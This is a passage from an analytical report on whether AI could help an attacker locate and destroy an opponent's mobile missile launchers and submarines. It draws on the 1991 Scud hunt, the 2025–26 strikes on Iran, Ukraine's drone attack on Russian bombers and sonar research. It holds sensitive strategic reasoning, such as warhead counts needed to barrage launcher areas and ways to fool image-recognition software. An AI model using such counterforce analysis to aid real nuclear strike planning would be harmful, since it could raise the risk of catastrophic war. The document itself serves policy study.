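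The time budget assumed 20 minutes of flight, but Fetter and Sankaran give 31 minutes for a long-range nuclear strike over 8,500 kilometers on a standard ballistic path. Even if analysis and approval took no time, the launcher could be anywhere in the same 1,340 square kilometers. With 20 minutes of analysis and 10 of approval, the total delay is 61 minutes and the area is about 5,200 square kilometers. Cutting analysis to one minute reduces the area by about half, to about 2,460 square kilometers, which is still larger than Greater London.

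A missile fired from a submarine close to shore would arrive sooner. Pimpale mentions a low, fast path that covers 2,000 kilometers in 10 minutes. If the attacker fired at once, the launcher would only have time to move somewhere within an area of about 140 square kilometers. But launchers deep inside Russia or China would be out of the missile's range.

An attacker that doesn't know where in the circle the launcher is could try to blanket the whole area with nuclear warheads. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take up to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen for one that can choose between roads or drive off them. At three dozen each, 100 launchers would take 3,600 warheads, more than twice the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that the New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia each. Halving the area of the circle would reduce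 the number needed to about 1,800, which is still above that limit.

### Weapons that can change course

The uncertainty area matters much less if the weapon can receive updates in flight or search for the launcher on its own. If the last update comes two minutes before impact, the weapon has to search about 6 square kilometers, however long it has been flying.

Operators can already redirect some conventional missiles in flight. The trade outlet iHLS reports an exercise in which a ground launcher fired a Tomahawk cruise missile at a target about 629 kilometers away. The missile used a two-way data link that lets operators change its target after launch. At a subsonic missile's usual speed, that flight takes about 42 minutes. A fleeing enemy launcher could drive 28 kilometers in that time, but an operator who could still see it could redirect the Tomahawk.

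American nuclear missiles can't adjust to a target's movement after launch, according to Fetter and Sankaran. The United States has chosen not to let them receive information in flight, for fear that an opponent could interfere with the link or divert a warhead. Ballistic missile warheads also can't maneuver once the missile releases them, about 10 minutes after launch. An attacker could build missiles without these limits, but it would need a lot of them.

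Redirectable weapons make tracking more important, since the accuracy of each update depends on it. These weapons are also often slow. Fetter and Sankaran note that cruise missiles would need hours to reach nuclear forces deep inside Russia or China. The software would have to track every launcher throughout the flight, while the defender would have hours to detect the missiles and respond. Drones that circle and search for targets on their own are similarly exposed to air defenses.

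The attacker also has to hit all the launchers at nearly the same time. It can't hunt for days, as Israel did in the 2025 campaign against Iran's mobile launchers that CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that an attacker would have to find and destroy the launchers within minutes or hours, in coordination with strikes on the rest of the opponent's nuclear forces.

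Pimpale is more optimistic about counterforce than most analysts but seems to accept this difficulty. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* says that even a well-executed first strike would probably miss some weapons, possibly including mobile launchers, and relies on missile defense to stop the surviving missiles.

### What the hider can do

Many of the best countermeasures need no AI. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Lalwani and Winter-Levy listed netting over roads, dummy launchers and faster vehicles, drawing partly on work by the nuclear analyst Thomas MacDonald. By the circle formula, if AI cuts the attacker's delay from 50 minutes to 31, raising the launcher's speed from 40 km/h to 65 restores the full 3,490 square kilometers that the attacker must search.

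Tunnels hide launchers from satellites. Jefferson Public Radio's *Commercial Satellites Reveal North Korean Missile Base* (2018) reports that commercial images exposed the Sakkanmol base, which has deep tunnels for storing missiles. The images couldn't show which tunnel held a missile. But a searcher that knows where the entrances are can watch them and start tracking any vehicle that drives out.

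Decoys make the attacker waste weapons. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 Iraqi mobile launchers, but a US Air Force survey quoted by Loss could not confirm any of them and concluded that most of the objects hit were decoys or other vehicles, such as tanker trucks. Sensors are far better now, but so are the tools for making decoys. Fetter and Sankaran think generative AI could produce imitation radio traffic that is hard to tell from real traffic. A state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one.

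Disguising a launcher as an ordinary vehicle may work even better than using decoys, because a good disguise makes every similar vehicle a false target, while each decoy adds only one. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a long-range missile that would travel in a vehicle that looked identical to a common semi-truck and weighed about the same as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran say that even the sharpest satellite pictures could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other semi-trucks on Soviet highways.

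Image-recognition software also has weaknesses that a hider can exploit. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a program misclassify it, and a change that fools one program often fools others. A hider without a copy of the attacker's software can therefore train a substitute, find a pattern that fools it and try that pattern on its launchers. Software can be defended against such changes, but researchers broke 13 of these defenses in a single 2020 study. Neither the hider nor the attacker has a method that always works.

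A state hiding its launchers can also corrupt the data the attacker's software learns from. If the launchers always travel with the same escort vehicles in peacetime, the software may learn to look for the escorts, and in a crisis the launchers can leave without them. Fetter and Sankaran point out that states may not use all their countermeasures in peacetime exercises, so the attacker would first encounter some of them during the strike.

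AI can probably also help the hider plan movements. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so software can work out when no radar will be overhead and schedule drives for those gaps. If the gaps average 29 minutes and there are hiding places every 10 kilometers, a launcher can drive between hiding places in 15 minutes without being seen. Software can also vary the routes, so the attacker has fewer patterns to learn. This planning loses most of its value if radar coverage becomes continuous. The hider could then jam the radars or destroy satellites to open new gaps, but Lalwani called attacks on satellites provocative.

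### Does AI thicken the fog of war?

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that AI may help the hider more than the searcher. Karadeniz's 2025 review of the book, also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes Geist's "fog-of-war machines", which would combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception to keep an opponent from forming an accurate picture. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* notes that, on this view, AI could help preserve nuclear deterrence.

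Geist gives two reasons why more sensors won't produce a complete picture, and the security scholar Herbert Lin explains both in another review, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025). In Lin's account of the reliability argument, a searcher that receives doubtful reports needs a theory of which ones to ignore. It can't get that theory from the reports, because any report that supports it may also be doubtful.

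Geist's other argument comes from computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem takes as it grows. More information rules out some false pictures of the battlefield, but it also adds to the work of checking which pictures fit the data. A computer can quickly match thousands of trucks across two satellite passes, but finding the best match across three or more passes at once can, in the worst case, take impractically long on any computer.

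Lin points out that this limit applies only to the worst case. Ordinary cases may be manageable, and an approximate answer is often good enough and much faster to find. Launchers also keep to roads, need fuel and can't move instantly between provinces, which reduces the number of possibilities. The complexity argument is therefore the weaker of Geist's two, although a hider could create hard cases by sending many identical trucks through the same tunnel.

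The opposing view is that sensor fusion makes deception much harder. Geist's book quotes the strategist Paul Bracken, who wrote the Foreign Policy Research Institute report *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), as expecting a "synergistic effect" when AI combines many kinds of sensor. Simple arithmetic supports Bracken. Suppose there are 100 launchers among a million other vehicles, each sensor flags 95 percent of the launchers and 1 percent of the other vehicles, and the sensors' errors are independent.

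| When the software reports a launcher | Launchers reported | Other vehicles reported |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor flags it | 95 | 10,000 |
| Two sensors both flag it | 90 | 100 |
| At least two of three sensors flag it | 99 | about 300 |

A list from one sensor has too many false alarms to be useful. Requiring two sensors to agree removes nearly all the false alarms but misses ten launchers. Adding a third sensor finds most of those ten and produces a list of about 400 vehicles, 99 of them launchers, without any improvement in the individual sensors.

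The result depends on the sensors failing independently, but a hider would try to make them fail together. Fusion makes deception more expensive but doesn't prevent it. A cheap decoy transmitter fools a radio receiver but leaves nothing for radar to detect, so the software can discard it. A full-size dummy with the right shape, heat and radio signals fools all three sensors, but costs more. A launcher that looks like a semi-truck, weighs the same and keeps its radio off misleads every sensor in the same way, so adding a fourth wouldn't help.

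Lin notes that the hider also knows its own launchers better than the attacker does, so it can run simulated attacks on them and keep the countermeasures that work. The attacker has to plan without knowing which countermeasures it will face. Geist's argument doesn't depend on hiding every launcher, because a few hidden ones may be enough to deter an attack.

Geist's case is strongest for launchers that have already dispersed and much weaker for those still in their garages. A state that keeps most of its launchers at base in peacetime needs time to send them out, and satellites can detect dozens of crews preparing to leave even if they can't follow a truck through a forest. Fetter and Sankaran warn that an attacker that spots those preparations may see a brief chance to strike before the launchers scatter. The attacker would then need only weapons that could reach a few known bases in time,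 and wouldn't have to track each launcher or barrage the countryside.

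## What have recent wars shown about destroying missiles and bombers on the ground?

Air forces are much better at hunting mobile missile launchers than they were in 1991, when the United States and its allies may not have destroyed a single one in Iraq. In 2026, US and Israeli aircraft probably disabled at least half of Iran's launchers, even if only temporarily. But this took weeks, Iran had weak air defenses and no nuclear weapons, and it was still firing in November. Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian bombers took much less time, but the bombers were parked in the open at air bases with known locations.

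### The failed Scud hunt of 1991

Iraq launched 88 Scud ballistic missiles during the Gulf War, nearly all at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Coalition intelligence had located 64 fixed launch positions in western Iraq, and aircraft destroyed or disabled them within days. But Iraq never tried to use those positions, according to *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, an essay on air power and mobile targets. It fired from trucks instead. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* counts 2,493 sorties (flights by individual aircraft) against Scud targets.

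Aircrews in the 1991 Gulf War reported striking 100 mobile Scud launchers, but all of these may have been decoys or other vehicles, according to the US Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents*. Commanders publicly claimed only 16, and Time reported that the Pentagon later backed away from its own damage estimates. UN inspectors found no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed any. Launchers were hard to find partly because they could be five miles from their firing point in ten minutes, which left a pilot about 78 square miles to search, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*.

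Iraq fired much less as the hunt went on, even though there were no confirmed kills. According to the US Department of Defense (1996), launches averaged five a day in the first 10 days of the war and one a day in the last 33. Crews who fear an attack hide more and fire less, so a falling rate of fire is weak evidence of how many launchers are left. US officials nevertheless relied heavily on this measure in 2026.

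### Israel's campaign in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, beginning a 12-day war. It quickly won control of the air over western and central Iran without losing a crewed aircraft. FPRI's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* describes armed drones that stayed over Iran throughout the campaign and found and hit many launchers, some shortly before they could fire. Israeli aircraft also attacked trucks carrying missiles, soldiers loading launchers and engineering vehicles repairing launch sites. CSIS adds that Israel had prepared for years and smuggled armed drones into Iran before the attack.

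On June 16, the Israeli military said it had destroyed more than 120 launchers, a third of Iran's total, which implies that Iran started with about 360. The spokesman said this had happened in one night. The next day, another official said the figure covered the whole campaign, according to *Israeli targeting of Iran's ballistic missiles raises questions* (Binnie, 2025). Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu later claimed that Israel had destroyed more than half of the launchers, while military officials estimated two-thirds.

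Binnie concluded from satellite images that Iran might be able to clear some of the tunnel entrances Israel hit, because Israel had used guided bombs that arrived at an angle, not heavy bombs that break through from above. One Israeli video showed a strike destroying a launcher built for old Scud-type missiles, which can't reach Israel. The launcher may have been one of several that Iran had left in the open.

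Iran had recovered by the time the next war began, eight months later. Simone Ledeen, a former Pentagon official, said it had fully rebuilt its missile arsenal (Hindustan Times, *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes*). Israeli sources put its launchers at about 470. If Iran really had 360 in June and lost half to two-thirds of them, it must have built, repaired or dug out about 290 to 350 in eight months. That is possible, because many Iranian launchers are commercial trucks with a missile rail added, and *Ballistic Missile Launchers* (Atashjameh, 2025) argues that Iran's truck industry can replace them quickly. Alternatively, Israel may have overstated how many launchers it destroyed or undercounted how many Iran started with.

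### The 2026 campaign against Iran's launchers

When the United States and Israel attacked on February 28, 2026, Iran still had most of its missile force in "missile cities", large tunnel complexes under mountains. In FPRI's assessment of the war (2026), Sam Lair thought this failure to disperse explained much of the attackers' success. Drones could watch the tunnel mouths, follow each launcher as it came out, and strike it or call in another weapon. Decker Eveleth noted in the same assessment that Iran had also not prepared to reload quickly in the field or recover broken-down launchers, so crews had to drive back to sites the drones were already watching.

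The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran’s ballistic missile crews* (2026) reports that crews did as much launch preparation as they could underground, including a checklist that took as little as an hour. They could then set up and fire in about 10 minutes at a launch site they had prepared and trained on. On a roadside or in a field, leveling the truck and redoing the calculations could add another 30 minutes. Once the missile was fired, satellites located the launch site from its heat and passed the coordinates to waiting aircraft, and the crew had to hide a vehicle up to 20 meters long.

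By March 4, Israel said it had destroyed more than 300 of the 470 launchers, or about 64 percent. Missile fire at the United Arab Emirates also fell sharply. The country counted 165 ballistic missiles fired at it in the first two days, then 9, 12 and 3 on the next three, according to *Race to the Bottom* (2026), a post by Fabian Hoffmann, a missile researcher at the Oslo Nuclear Project.

Launcher losses then slowed sharply. On March 12, Israeli officials put them at about two-thirds, compared with 60 percent a week earlier, while two Western assessments still put them at 60 percent. Out of 470 launchers, the increase to two-thirds is about 30 in a week, after roughly 280 in the opening phase. The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, quotes the Carnegie Endowment's Ankit Panda as saying that Iran might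 be saving its launchers by firing less and using more drones.

By then, some crews had moved into barns, woods and the shade of bridges. They still needed trucks to bring more missiles, and the trucks revealed some of their positions. Others stayed hidden for longer. The Jerusalem Post reports that one team fired at Israel from a water facility that had been quiet for most of the nearly three weeks before. That same week, two senior sources in the Israeli military, which was doing the counting, gave different estimates of the share of launchers the air force had destroyed or neutralized. One said 75 percent and the other said about 60 percent, a difference of 70 launchers.

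The gap between Israeli and US estimates was wider. In *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN in early April that US intelligence thought about half of Iran's launchers were intact. Israeli officials put the share still operational at 20 to 25 percent. The Pentagon called CNN's account "completely wrong", and the White House pointed out that Iranian missile and drone attacks had fallen by 90 percent.

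The US estimate of Iran's surviving launchers rose after the April 8 ceasefire. According to early May assessments obtained by the New York Times and reprinted in Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), Iran still had about 70 percent of its mobile launchers and had regained access to about 90 percent of its underground missile sites. Admiral Cooper of Central Command told the Senate that such reports were "not accurate" but gave no figure of his own. FDD, a Washington think tank that favors further strikes, estimates in *Evaluating the Damage to Iran’s Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026) that Iran lost about half its launchers.

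The fighting resumed in July. In November, US intelligence estimated that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*. On November 22, President Trump said Iran had fired more drones and missiles in the past week than at any other time in the war but had done no damage, according to CBS News' *Iran says it will use all means to end U.S. blockade*. He did not say how many were missiles.

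### Why the counts disagree

The table converts the main estimates into numbers of launchers, assuming that they all start from the Israeli figure of 470. The US starting figure isn't public, so the American rows are rougher.

| Time (2026) | Who made the estimate | Share destroyed or out of use | Launchers left, out of 470 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 12 | Israeli military | about two-thirds | 157 |
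| Third week of the war | One senior Israeli source | 75% | 118 |
| Third week of the war | Another senior Israeli source | 60% | 188 |
| Early April | Israeli military | 75–80% | 94–118 |
| Early April | US intelligence | about 50% | 235 |
| Early May | US intelligence | about 30% | 329 |

Much of the disagreement in April came from launchers trapped underground. Israel Hayom's *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact* explains that Israel removed these from its count, while the United States kept them in. On these figures, this difference could account for about 120 to 140 launchers.

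So many launchers were trapped because US commanders chose to seal the entrances at many sites and leave the tunnels standing. They had a limited number of bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for a possible war with China or North Korea. Closing some entrances also forced crews to use the few that remained, where drones were waiting. But Iran had bulldozers, and satellite images later showed that it had dug out some of the blocked entrances.

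If the April figure already included buried launchers, digging them out doesn't fully explain why the US estimate rose between April and May. Iran may also have repaired or built launchers, or analysts may have decided that some launchers counted as destroyed hadn't been. i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes* reports that many of the sites hit probably contained dummies, and that Iran could get some launchers working again within hours of a strike.

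The prewar count of Iran's missiles is even less reliable. Israel thought Iran had about 2,500 ballistic missiles before the war. By November, Iran had fired more than 2,200, was building about 50 a month, and still had at least 1,700 left, according to Western estimates in World Israel News' *Iran has 2,500 ballistic missiles in arsenal, US intel believes* (2026). These numbers are inconsistent, because even if air strikes had destroyed no missiles, 2,500 plus eight months of production minus 2,200 would leave only about 700. The likely explanation, from FDD, is that Israeli estimates usually count only missiles that can reach Israel and leave out the short-range ones that Iran fires at its Gulf neighbors. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, said such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information".

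The Israeli method of counting launchers is reasonable for a conventional campaign, because a launcher trapped behind rubble for two weeks can't fire during that time. The American method is safer for a disarming first strike, since the trapped launcher could still be used for nuclear retaliation once it is dug out.

### How much of this was AI?

Recent wars have probably shown less about destroying missiles and bombers on the ground than the pace of AI-supported targeting might suggest. In an analysis for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Hoffmann calls the June 2025 campaign against Iran arguably the first to destroy mobile launchers from the air on a large scale. Hoffmann credits three factors, none of which is AI: intelligence gathered before the war about storage bases and dispersal routes, drones that could circle over Iran almost unopposed, and Iran's decision to keep its missiles in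 large bunkers.

The coalition controlled the air over Iraq in 1991, as the attackers later did over Iran, but that was not enough to destroy Iraq's missile launchers. Those launchers were out in the desert, and the coalition had no armed drones that could watch one tunnel entrance all day. Iran's launchers had to come out of a limited number of tunnel entrances, and the attackers knew where many of them were. Watching known entrances requires much simpler software than searching a whole country.

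AI very likely helped people watch more drone feeds at once and pass targets on faster. Neither military has published how many launchers it found with AI's help, or how many it would have missed without it. The plateau in March is some evidence that processing wasn't the main limit. The software was as fast in the second week as in the first, but the number of launchers destroyed barely rose, presumably because fewer were coming into view. AI could still have had a large effect in the first few days, when many crews were emerging at once and minutes mattered.

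A better test of AI would be a force that had scattered before the war, leaving no entrances to watch. The closest example in this war was the part of Iran's force that hid in the countryside. CNN's sources said Iran had some success firing from mobile launchers and driving away before anyone could track them.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's Security Service launched small armed drones from cargo trucks that it had moved close to Russian air bases. The operation, called Spider's Web, took 18 months to plan. According to CSIS, it successfully targeted 40 aircraft, including Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons and which Russia will struggle to replace.

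The figure of forty is close to Ukraine's claim, but US officials told Reuters that week that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. CSIS also cites expert estimates that the attack may have damaged or destroyed up to 70 percent of Russia's operational strategic bombers. That share is high partly because many of Russia's bombers were already unfit to fly, and it includes aircraft that were only damaged.

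AI seems to have played a small part in the attack. Ukraine's Security Service said that pilots steered the drones remotely, and that when some drones lost their signal, software took over and flew them along a preset route. This may have let some drones hit targets they would otherwise have missed. AI did little to help find the targets, since anyone with commercial satellite images can see a large bomber on a runway. The attack worked because Ukraine got the trucks close to the airfields.

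An attack from just outside the base is about the worst case for bombers because it leaves them almost no time to take off. Israeli agents attacked Iran's air defenses in a similar way that month. CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century* predicts that other states will copy the method, but notes that it takes long preparation and that an attacker can't repeat it without rebuilding the networks behind it. Russia lost bombers but kept its second-strike capability because its missile silos, mobile launchers and submarines were untouched.

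### What carries over to a nuclear-armed opponent

Some lessons from Iran should worry nuclear planners. CSIS cites the scholars Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, who argued in 2014 that the Scud hunt was a poor guide to an attack on nuclear forces because the intelligence and the stakes would be very different. Israel's years of preparation in Iran look more like what a state planning such an attack would do. An attacker using nuclear weapons could also destroy many of the tunnel bases that conventional bombs only sealed, and wouldn't have to win control of the air first.

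The attacks on Iran's missile launchers in 2026 were too slow to have disarmed a nuclear-armed state before it could fire. Israel's opening strikes killed about 40 senior Iranian officials in roughly 40 seconds, FPRI reports, so near-simultaneous attacks are possible when the attacker knows where the targets are. Destroying the launchers took days and then weeks, because aircraft had to wait for them to come out into the open. Iran fired an estimated 600 to 700 ballistic missiles in the first six days. If one in a hundred had carried a nuclear warhead, Iran would have launched six or seven nuclear missiles even while the hunt for its launchers was going well.

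Killing Iran's leaders didn't stop the firing either. Hoffmann thinks small units kept going under orders and authority they had received in advance, though their attacks became smaller and less coordinated. A nuclear-armed state could give its units similar orders and authority. That would make retaliation more certain, but it would also let junior officers start a nuclear war because they mistakenly believed their leaders were dead.

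Even if Israel's most favorable claim from mid-March was right and 75 percent of the launchers had been disabled, nearly 120 remained. If an attack on 100 nuclear launchers had an independent 75 percent chance of disabling each one, it would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of disabling them all.

How many of China's mobile missiles would survive a US nuclear strike depends heavily on whether China has put them on alert. CSIS modeled such a strike and found that very few would survive if they were in their peacetime garrisons. If they were on high alert in the 2030s, after further improvements in US surveillance, at most 22 launchers would remain, with fewer than 30 working warheads of 425 kilotons, each enough to devastate a city. CSIS warns against exploiting this apparent advantage because the United States would have to hold back much of its arsenal to deter Russia, its conventional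 cruise missiles couldn't reach silos deep inside China, and it could not count on flying drones over China as it did over Iran.

The obvious lesson for a state with mobile launchers is to disperse them early. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea’s Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026) notes that dispersed, camouflaged launchers have historically survived well even when the enemy controlled the air. It expects North Korea to consider adding decoys and small bunkers and dispersing its launchers earlier, perhaps as soon as US forces start to gather in the region, even though this could alarm Washington or Seoul. KEI's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* (2026) warns that the war may lead North Korea to use nuclear weapons sooner, which would make starting a campaign like the one against Iran far more dangerous.

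## Can AI make submarines at sea trackable?

AI can help navies pick submarine sounds out of ocean noise, but only if a sensor is in the right part of the ocean and the submarine is loud enough for it to detect. US missile submarines on patrol will therefore probably stay hidden for at least the next 20 years. The risk is greater for countries with few submarines, noisy ones or only narrow routes to the open sea.

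### Why finding a submarine once isn't enough

Submarines at sea are the most survivable part of most large nuclear arsenals. Satellites can photograph mobile missile launchers on land and submarines in port or on the surface, but light and radar barely penetrate deep water. A nuclear-powered submarine can also stay submerged for months and move in any direction, while a mobile launcher mostly keeps to roads.

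*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) divides the hunt for a submarine into stages, each of which can fail. Detection means deciding whether a sensor's data contain a target. Classification means deciding whether that target is a missile submarine or something else, such as a whale, a fishing boat or a decoy. Tracking means following the target from one detection to the next, as with mobile launchers. A day after the last detection, a submarine moving at 10 km/h could be anywhere in an area of about 180,000 square kilometers. An attacker planning a disarming first strike would need a current track on every submarine at sea.

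More sensitive software misses fewer submarines but raises more false alarms. As in the search for mobile launchers, even a tiny error rate causes trouble. At a million yes-or-no decisions an hour, a false-alarm rate of one in a million produces 24 false alarms a day. AI can improve this trade-off but can't remove it. Stefanick warns that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking software can fail even with unlimited computing power, because it links false contacts into plausible tracks.

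### What AI adds to sonar

Sound travels much farther through seawater than light or radio, so sonar is still the main way to find submarines. Passive sonar picks up noise from machinery and propellers. It doesn't reveal the searcher's position, but it gives only the direction of a sound and, at best, a rough distance.

AI helps detect submarines by separating their faint machinery sounds from the noise of waves, shipping and marine life. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined AI, quantum sensors, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, an improvement Sanchez calls evolutionary. According to Stefanick, published AI methods still perform worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, doubling the detection range requires picking out a signal a quarter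 as strong. In the deep South China Sea, background noise can vary a hundredfold between winter and summer, so a change of season can affect detection more than a large improvement in software.

Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. A British and a French missile submarine did so in the Atlantic in 2009.

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. AI can help distinguish a submarine's echo from echoes off the seabed. But software can't change the fact that a submarine can usually detect the pulse from much farther away than the sonar can detect the submarine, which gives the submarine time to leave. A navy defending its own waters has less need to hide, so it can use active sonar freely and place silent receivers away from the transmitter.

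In July 2026, the US Navy tested AI sonar software called SensorMAX during a multinational exercise near Hawaii. Helicopters dropped sonobuoys, floating devices that pick up underwater sound, and the software helped crews identify targets. According to its developer, Lockheed Martin, the software lets a crew monitor eight sonobuoys at once, twice as many as before, and operators can retrain it on a new sound in under five minutes (Peck, 2026, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*). This is a gain if crews were too busy to monitor more buoys. Neither figure measures how far away a buoy can detect a submarine, and helicopters still have to drop the buoys within that range.

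### A search example

Stefanick calculates how long a search in waters near Russia or China would take, under assumptions that favor the hunter. Five missile submarines patrol 3 million square kilometers, each in its own fifth of the area, and the hunter knows the boundaries. Two attack submarines, which are built to hunt ships and other submarines, search each fifth. Each attack submarine detects everything within 10 kilometers and travels at 10 km/h, so it sweeps a strip 20 kilometers wide, or 200 square kilometers an hour. Together the ten sweep 2,000 square kilometers an hour and cover the whole area in 63 days.

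That would be enough if the missile submarines stayed still, but a moving submarine can slip into water that the hunters have already searched. The chance of having found a particular one after t days is then

1 − e^(−t/T)

where T is the 63 days needed to cover the area once. Reaching 95 percent takes about three times as long, or roughly six months. After 60 days, the chance of having found all five is only about 10 percent.

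The example so far assumes no false alarms. According to Stefanick, false alarms barely slow a search if the number per hour, multiplied by the hours needed to check each one, is far below one. The table adds false alarms to the example, assuming that an attack submarine stops searching while it checks one. The last column uses an area ten times as large, which is roughly the ratio Stefanick gives of US patrol areas to Russian or Chinese ones.

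| False alarms per attack submarine, per 24 hours of searching | Time to check each | Time to a 95% chance of finding a given submarine, 3 million km² | Same, 30 million km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 187 days | 5.1 years |
| 6 | 2 hours | 281 days | 7.7 years |
| 6 | 1 minute | 188 days | 5.1 years |
| 60 | 2 hours | 3.1 years | 31 years |
| 60 | 1 minute | 195 days | 5.3 years |

With 60 false alarms a day, crews spend five-sixths of their time checking them, and faster processing makes the search almost six times as fast. With six a day, faster processing shortens the search by a third. The search still takes at least 187 days however fast the processing is, because ten submarines can sweep only so much water in a day. One minute per check is also optimistic, because a submarine using passive sonar often has to move and listen from a second position before its crew can tell how far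 away a contact is.

AI could also shorten the search to 94 days, half the time, if software could recover the weaker signal at twice the detection range. Predicting where submarines patrol could also halve the time if it halved the search area. Horowitz mentions Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research program that aimed to use ocean data and AI to outperform people at tracking. But if missile submarines vary their patrols at random, software has few patterns to learn for predicting where they will be.

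### Waiting at narrow passages

A navy that knows where submarines must pass can search there instead of across the whole ocean. During the Cold War, the United States laid arrays of microphones on the seabed, a system called SOSUS. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of how well a SOSUS array could detect submarines in the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometer gap between Japanese islands that leads from the East China Sea to the Pacific. The estimated detection range for a slow submarine was 5 to 52 kilometers using its overall noise, and 30 to 63 kilometers using the steady tones of its machinery.

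At the shortest of those ranges, covering the strait would take 25 arrays using overall noise but only five using tones. Signal processing can therefore replace a lot of hardware. But navies have analyzed tones for decades, so AI has to improve on the five-array result.

AI also lets a navy use many sensors without a person listening to each one. ExecutiveBiz's *Ultra Maritime Demonstrates Sea Spear Sonar System* (2026) describes a portable sonar that repeatedly detected, tracked and classified underwater drones in a US Navy exercise. Its maker is combining it with a seabed network for use at narrow passages. The exercise tested port defense against drones, which is a different problem from detecting a missile submarine passing through a strait.

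Detecting a submarine as it leaves a strait gives the hunter only a starting point. After a day at 10 km/h, the submarine could be anywhere in a half-circle of about 90,000 square kilometers. Ten attack submarines would need 45 hours to cover that area once, and the area would keep growing while they searched.

The alternative is for an attack submarine to wait outside port and follow the missile submarine from the start of its patrol. The US Navy did this to Soviet submarines in the Cold War. Stefanick quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who said "we could do a body count" of them, in port or at sea. US submarines could do this because they were quieter than Soviet ones and could speed up without being heard. This let them maneuver to work out a target's distance when sonar gave only its direction. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely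 to regain that advantage over Russia or gain it over China.

### Magnetic sensors, wakes and satellites

A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and sensors can typically detect this distortion from about 1 kilometer away. Some researchers claim that quantum magnetometers, which use the behavior of atoms to measure magnetic fields, could detect it from 6 kilometers. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so at 6 kilometers it is 216 times weaker than at 1 kilometer.

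If the 6-kilometer claim is right, an aircraft carrying such a sensor at 400 km/h would sweep about 4,800 square kilometers an hour, more than twice as much as all ten attack submarines in the search example combined. CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* argues that quantum sensors could nullify weapons that depend on stealth. *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz's 2026 testimony to a US congressional commission, reports that Chinese researchers have already tested a quantum sensor on a drone.

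AI can help filter out the magnetic noise that the search aircraft and the seabed produce. But Stefanick points out that a more sensitive sensor is easier to fool with magnetic decoys, and that an aircraft can't safely search waters that the other side's air defenses cover. 9DASHLINE's *Quantum sensors and submarine invulnerability* concludes that quantum sensors won't make missile submarines vulnerable enough to threaten deterrence.

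A moving submarine also leaves a wake of turbulence and slight temperature changes, which can reach the surface and show up in satellite radar images. The United States and the Soviet Union researched wake detection extensively during the Cold War. AI could search far more images for wakes than people can, but the signal is weakest when a submarine is deep and slow, which is how missile submarines patrol, and wind hides it further. Stefanick found no evidence that satellite radar could reliably detect a submarine patrolling this way without many false alarms.

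Lasers can detect objects in the upper ocean by timing the reflections of short pulses of light. Stefanick estimates that a satellite passing over a submarine 10 meters wide would need to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit it often enough, and any other object of that width would produce a false contact. Clouds block the light, and they cover the Taiwan Strait 50 to nearly 80 percent of the time. AI can combine observations from clear periods with other data, but it can't recover the observations lost to clouds.

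### Underwater drones

The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* suggests that reliable AI could eventually coordinate swarms of drones to find and follow missile submarines, or even watch a whole ocean. AI would help the drones navigate, avoid obstacles and decide which contacts to follow.

AI wouldn't give underwater drones more energy. Stefanick cites a Chinese study in which a large drone with an improved power system could travel 2,780 kilometers at 9.3 km/h. At that speed, it could follow a submarine for about 12 days, but submarines can stay out for months. At 19 km/h, it would run out of power after 560 kilometers, or little more than a day. Much larger drones go farther, and China is testing 40-meter designs with a claimed range of 18,500 kilometers. But long-range drones generally use noisy diesel engines, and one with a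 quiet nuclear reactor would cost nearly as much as an attack submarine.

Drones could also follow a submarine in relays. Radio barely works underwater, so they would have to signal each other by sound. Stefanick calculates that if a signal carries 10 kilometers, covering 10 million square kilometers would take about 100,000 drones on station at all times, with many more in transit or under repair. Smarter drones wouldn't reduce that number, because it depends on how far the signals carry. Signals loud enough to carry 10 kilometers might also alert the submarine's crew.

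### Will the oceans become transparent?

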